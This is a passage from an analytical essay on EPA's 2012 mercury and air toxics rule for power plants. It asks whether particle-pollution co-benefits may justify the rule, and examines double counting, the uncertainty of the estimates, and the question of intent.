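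Hurka accepts a similar asymmetry for war, where he counts economic harms but not economic benefits. His defenders can say that killing people is worse than failing to save them, but that defence does not work well here because the particles come from the power plants. A rule that reduces them stops the plants from harming people, and its costs are mostly financial.

A better defence of the opponents' view is that the government may make people pay only for purposes the legislature has approved. EPA expected the 2012 rule to raise electricity prices by an average of 3.1%. A customer could accept that cleaner air is worth the money and still object that Congress authorised this programme only to control toxic pollutants.

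### A narrow power and a wider goal

Congress gave EPA a separate way to deal with ordinary particles. EPA sets a national limit on fine dust in outdoor air, and each state plans how to meet it, which lets the state choose between cleaning up power plants, factories or traffic. EPA could bypass that process if it could justify almost any rule on toxic pollutants by the particles the rule removed. Mercury accounted for only about 0.01% of the dollar benefits in 2011, so this worry is understandable. In *Michigan*, Justice Thomas objected more generally to letting EPA decide "which policy goals EPA wishes to pursue".

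This is a strong objection to a rule whose stated target is a pretext. If EPA limited a harmless trace metal only because the filter that catches it also catches soot, the agency would be using its power over toxic pollutants to control soot, a job that Congress had assigned to another part of the law.

The 2012 rule is different, because Congress had named mercury and ordered studies of emissions from power plants. EPA also had little freedom to make the rule stricter to reduce particles, because once it decided to regulate, the law tied the minimum standards to what the best-performing 12% of similar plants had already achieved. We can apply the delivery robot test by asking whether EPA would have set the same limits if the particle problem had already been solved. For the minimum standards, it probably would have. The objection is stronger against the tighter particle limit of 2024, because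 EPA had more discretion over it.

A middle position resembles Hurka's view that some goods can strengthen the case for a war only once there is a sufficient cause. EPA would first have to show, without mentioning co-benefits, that toxic pollutants were dangerous enough to need regulating. It could then count every effect, good or bad, in deciding whether the rule was worth the cost. This reading fits the phrase "appropriate and necessary" quite well, since the danger from toxic pollutants would make a rule necessary and the rule's overall effects would make it appropriate. The Supreme Court has neither adopted nor rejected it.

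### Counting the same lives twice

Another objection is that regulators may count the same benefit twice. Suppose a mercury rule makes a plant install a scrubber that prevents 100 deaths a year, and a later rule on particles would have required the same scrubber. If regulators credit each rule with preventing those 100 deaths, they will count 200 prevented deaths a year when the scrubber prevents only 100.

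Analysts can avoid double counting by comparing each rule with what would have happened without it, including the effects of other rules. They then assign both the benefits and the cost of the scrubber to the first rule, and neither to the second. If the second rule would have required the scrubber five years later anyway, they credit the first rule only for those five years. Since a careful comparison prevents double counting, the risk of it does not justify valuing the co-benefit at zero.

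The 2011 estimates avoid one form of double counting but raise another question. EPA said that a large fraction of the particle benefits would occur in places where the air already met the national limit, then an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Enforcing the limit would not have made those places clean up further, so the same benefits could not also be credited to enforcement. But EPA had set the limit to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and critics can fairly ask why it expected to save thousands of lives in places that already met it. EPA answered that the limit does not mark a level of zero risk. In March 2024 it acted on that view by lowering the limit to 9 micrograms, but it has since asked the appeals court to cancel the change.

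Judging the rule's past effects also requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. EPA says that the 2012 rule "has driven" sharp reductions in toxic emissions, and that coal-burning plants released 90% less mercury in 2021 than before the rule. Power companies were also replacing coal with cheap natural gas during those years. In 2020 EPA had declined to estimate the rule's actual effects because they would be hard to separate from the effects of changes in gas supply, electricity demand and other regulations. The rule very probably caused some of the fall in emissions, but the 90% figure does not show how much.

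### How uncertain are the estimates?

The estimate of 11,000 deaths depends heavily on extrapolation, because the study behind it measured particle levels only down to 10 micrograms per cubic metre, and just 11% of the predicted deaths would have occurred at or above that level. The study behind the estimate of 4,200 deaths measured levels down to 7.5 micrograms, which covered 73% of them. EPA assumed that the risk continues to fall in a straight line at lower levels, and that all fine particles are equally deadly whatever they are made of.

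The rule still passes a severe test that counts only the deaths within each study's measured range, though just barely with the higher estimate. EPA valued the adult deaths in the lower estimate at $34 billion, and the 73% within the range come to about $25 billion, well above the cost. It valued those in the higher estimate at $87 billion, and the 11% within the range come to about $9.6 billion, almost exactly the cost.

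The statistical ranges are also wide. For the study with fewer deaths, the 95% confidence interval for total benefits ran from $3.2 billion to $110 billion, so EPA could not rule out that the rule would cost more than it was worth. This uncertainty is a poor reason to treat the benefits as zero, because the same interval includes values far above the central estimate. It also doesn't depend on whether the benefit was intended, since a rule designed to reduce particles would rely on the same studies.

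The cost was uncertain too. Of the later estimates that EPA reviewed in 2020, one put the actual cost at about $2 billion a year in the early years, and another, from an industry association, put total spending on equipment and operation at more than $18 billion. These figures are hard to compare because they cover different things. Reilly (2021), in *EPA air reg's price tag*, concluded that the real cost was a fraction of the original forecast. At $2 billion a year, about 5% of the low estimate of co-benefits would have covered the cost. But the priced benefits of reducing mercury would still have fallen far short of it, as EPA argued when it withdrew the finding.

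### Was the cleaner air unintended?

EPA certainly foresaw the cleaner air and publicised it. In a fact sheet, EPA (2015) wrote that the standards would prevent up to 11,000 premature deaths and 130,000 asthma attacks each year. This publicity does not show that EPA was aiming at the benefit, since a council can advertise a fall in burglaries that had no influence on where it put the lamps.

The word "co-benefit" does not show whether a benefit was intended either, because it describes how the benefit relates to the law, not to anyone's aims. If an official had worked on the mercury rule only because she wanted less soot, she would have intended the cleaner air, but it would still have been a co-benefit.

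EPA intended the plants to catch particles, but only as a means of catching arsenic and lead. The lives saved by removing the other 99% of the dust were not a means to that end. The cut in sulphur dioxide was more clearly a side effect, since a scrubber that removed only the toxic acid gases would have served the rule's purpose equally well.

EPA may also have needed the co-benefits to issue the rule, even if its only purpose was to reduce toxic pollutants. A 1993 executive order tells agencies to adopt a regulation only if its benefits justify its costs, as far as the law allows, and White House officials review major rules before publication. Without the benefits of reducing particles, they might have stopped a rule that cost $9.6 billion and had only a few million dollars in other priced benefits. EPA's formal finding is poor evidence of whether the agency needed the co-benefits, because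 its lawyers had good reason to base the finding on toxic pollutants alone. Records of the White House review would be more useful.

In 2016, EPA named the co-benefits as part of a separate ground for its finding, which made them one of its stated reasons for regulating power plants. It dropped that reason in 2020 and restored it in 2023. Its 2026 *Fact Sheet* praises the 2012 standards only for reducing toxic pollutants, although the filters and scrubbers still remove soot.
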